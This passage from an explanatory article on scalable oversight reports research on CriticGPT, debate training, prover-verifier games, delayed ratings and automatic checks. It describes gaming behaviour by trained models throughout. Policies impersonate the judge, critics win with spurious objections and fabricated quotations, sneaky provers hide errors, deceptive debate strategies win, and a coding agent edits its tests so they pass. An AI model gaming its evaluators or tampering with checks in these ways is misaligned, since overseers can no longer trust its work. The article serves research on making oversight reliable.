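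CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also raised more false alarms and trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also invented more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They raised fewer false alarms than it did, but more than contractors working without help.

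McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed a false alarm. Even so, the figures suggest that a fair number of flawed answers in the training data had been rated "flawless".

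These results all concern fixed answers. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train one policy on ratings from annotators with a critic and another on ratings from annotators without one, but this was too expensive. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, which a policy could learn to exploit instead.

Later work has examined when a critic helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a model proposed an answer, a critic attacked it and a weaker model judged. Debate reliably helped only if the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was after reading the proposer's case alone. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report improvements for three pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. They add that the judge also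 needs a minimum level of ability. The tasks differed a lot in difficulty, so the experiments can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from more general differences between the models. The experiments also involved no training, so neither the proposer nor the critic could learn the judge's weaknesses.

### A critic trained alongside the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

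For each problem, the policy acts as the generator, reasoning privately and then writing a solution. The same network, under different instructions, acts as the critic, which reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In this constant-sum game, the two rewards always add up to 1, so each side can gain only at the other's expense. Training makes solutions and critiques with higher rewards more likely, while the judge stays fixed.

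The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not to set these rewards. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it, so the experiment simulates a supervisor less capable than the system being trained.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
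| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge in place of true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This estimate is rough because it rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The runs with a critic also differed in their word limits or instructions.

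When the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also relied on unjustified shortcuts and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic was added, the policy did not learn the impersonation, but it still used the shortcuts, which are closer to the errors that people miss. A person would probably notice a solution that announced its own verdict, so the critic was partly preventing a trick that works mainly on models.

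#### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

Saving the model at its peak and discarding the rest of the run requires true answers, which a developer who needs a judge usually lacks. That developer sees only the reward, which rises both before and after the peak, so stopping at the right moment would be luck. With the critic, training for too long did little harm, and Kenton and colleagues consider this more useful in practice than the higher peak.

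They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If *a* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the right answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it accepts and *d* the wrong answers it rejects, then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d) )

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The score fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with the critic. But judges with the same MCC can have different false-positive rates. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones scores 0.52, as does a judge that accepts 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A critic rewarded for getting solutions rejected probably pushes the judge towards the second pattern, with fewer wrong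 answers accepted and more right ones rejected, but the MCC can't confirm that this happened.

#### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic also trains on the judge's approval, so it has the same incentive to mislead as the policy. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty, kept the game balanced.

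The limits did not make the critic honest. One set of instructions told it to confirm solutions that were correct, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely agreed that a solution was correct, whatever its instructions, because doing so earned no reward. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. A short limit also has a drawback, since some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

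Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a one-sided critic is acceptable, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Developers would discard the critiques and release only the model that writes the solutions, so users would never see the critic's false claims. The critic's purpose is to improve the solutions, and the argument holds as long as true objections win more often than false ones. They concede that the critic's behaviour gives little confidence that this is so, and that the critic has the advantage of seeing the solution before choosing its objection.

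A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less reassuring. They also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why that team capped the length of its reasoning. But Kenton and colleagues' own critic behaved in much the same way until they limited its words, so the experiments may differ only in degree.

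A critic's spurious objections lead a judge to reject correct answers. Unlike convincing wrong answers, they raise the evaluation error rate without raising the false-positive rate. A generator trained with such a critic may still improve if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones despite the objections.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic's output then included fabricated quotations from the solution and claims that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy nearly to the level achieved with the standard judge and critic, even though the replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

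Two simpler remedies failed. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions, the usual way to collect preferences for RLHF, than when it scored each solution separately. Requiring short numbered steps, which should make a solution easier to check, lowered peak accuracy, and performance then degraded faster. A critic that was not trained alongside the generator was no better than no critic.

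A further experiment tested how easily a critic learns to argue persuasively for the truth. The researchers froze the generator and rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking or defending a solution. The critic learned slowly under this reward but learned well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, so it could recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have been too resistant to argument, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

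#### Selecting for persuasiveness

Persuasiveness can also help a judge when both sides are persuasive. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) held debates about stories from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues used for their reading task. Two copies of a model defended opposite answers, and a third model judged without seeing the story. The researchers left the models unchanged and improved the written strategies that the debaters followed. They started with 35 strategies, kept the ones that won most often, had a model write variations on them, and repeated this for 20 generations.

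Strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts when both debaters used them. In one setting the correlation between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.89, but this was based on only 10 questions and included a family of deliberately inept strategies, such as making incoherent arguments, kept for comparison. These would produce a strong correlation even if persuasiveness made no difference to accuracy among the competent strategies. In an example run, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

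This result can differ from that of Wei and colleagues, whose persuasive prosecutors fabricated more and more evidence, because those prosecutors spoke unopposed. In a debate, both sides can make better arguments, and the side with the truth may gain more from them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by training the debaters. Its debaters had to defend the answer they were assigned, so the training could improve the judge's verdicts but not the choice of answer.

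Results with human judges are more mixed. As Kenton and colleagues summarise them, studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that short debates did not significantly improve people's accuracy on QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 with more persuasive models whose quotations the judges could trust. These studies all tested whether debate helps people judge answers. Kenton and colleagues always used a model as the judge, so their experiment does not show whether people would accept fewer errors from a policy trained with a critic.

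### Solutions trained to be checkable

Another approach trains the policy to write answers that a reader of limited ability can judge as right or wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In the main experiments, the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

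Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, which must be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. Unlike debate training, this method requires the true answers, because the reward depends on them.

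The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, excluded four whose verdicts were no better than chance, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so changes in the models' accuracy could not distort the comparison.

| Training | Accuracy at mathematics | People's accuracy as judges |
|---|---|---|
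| Initial model | Lowest | High |
| Reward for correct answers only | Highest | Much lower |
| Checkable solutions | About halfway between | As high as for the initial model |

People's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from one round to the next and ended at the same level as their accuracy on the initial model's solutions. So the method kept solutions readable as the model improved, but didn't make them easier to judge than at the start. Accuracy counts both wrong solutions accepted and correct solutions rejected, so, like the MCC, it can stay steady while the false-positive rate changes.

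The checkable model was less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that its performance improved half as much. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively.

The sneaky role also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In one of its late solutions, two friends need paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, but the correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The rest of the solution is orderly, and this one error makes the final answer $100 each instead of $75. In a small pilot study, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went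 on. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot was flawed because its ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired.

The same pilot included a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover's reward was simply the verifier's score. Retraining the verifier after each round generally made it harder to exploit, but people's accuracy at checking the prover's answers did not change significantly.

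The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiments, training became unstable and produced weak, unreadable solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover performed well but wrote poorly. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of correctness by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to solve problems, and the translator rewrites its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the original method. They did not test the translations on people. That test would be important because the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator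 had to present those wrong answers as clearly as it could, which may expose the mistakes or make them more believable.

### Ratings given after the outcome

The simulated users who rewarded a false restaurant booking gave their rating before anyone had arrived at the restaurant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying the rating. A chatbot advised a customer, for example on which product to buy. A language model then simulated what happened when the customer acted on the advice, and the evaluator rated the chatbot only after seeing this outcome. A false claim about a product's features might win approval during the conversation but would lose it once the customer had the product.

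The training used only simulated feedback, and people then tried the finished chatbots. They achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on later ratings than with one trained on immediate ratings. Few other remedies have been used to train a model that people then tested.

Rating answers later works only when a mistake has consequences that the evaluator would see. A missing product feature shows up quickly, but a misreading of a story may never cause the reader trouble, and a program with a rare bug may run well for months. For such answers, a later rating could be as mistaken as an immediate one.

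### Automatic checks

A persuasive wrong answer earns no reward when a program checks each answer against the truth. Using true answers gave the highest accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and the oracle reward limited the rise in false positives in Wen and colleagues' control.

Training a model against a correctness check can still make its answers harder to read. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to spot mistakes. Automatic checks can therefore reduce the number of errors that reach users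 while making each one harder to catch. This could have happened without the model learning anything about persuasion, since the reward did not favour clarity.

Final-answer checks also ignore the reasoning, so a policy can earn full reward for a correct answer reached by a flawed argument. What a policy learns from true answers may also carry over less fully to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much larger when they used true answers than when they used a judge. One explanation they offer is that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, a trick that exploits the judge on a few problems could work on many others.

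A partial check, such as Wen and colleagues' two simple tests, recreates the original problem because it accepts any error it doesn't test for. Adding tests lets fewer kinds of errors pass, but training then favors the ones that still do, just as it favors errors that a human judge misses. Hidden tests would stop a policy from tailoring a program to visible examples, but a policy that tries thousands of programs still learns which kinds pass.

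A policy that can act on its surroundings can also tamper with the tests that determine its reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that finds a flaw in its training environment and changes the tests so that they all pass, which earns it the reward for success. They hope that a critic could report such tampering to a judge, but they have so far tested debate training only on mathematics problems, where the policy had no tests to alter.
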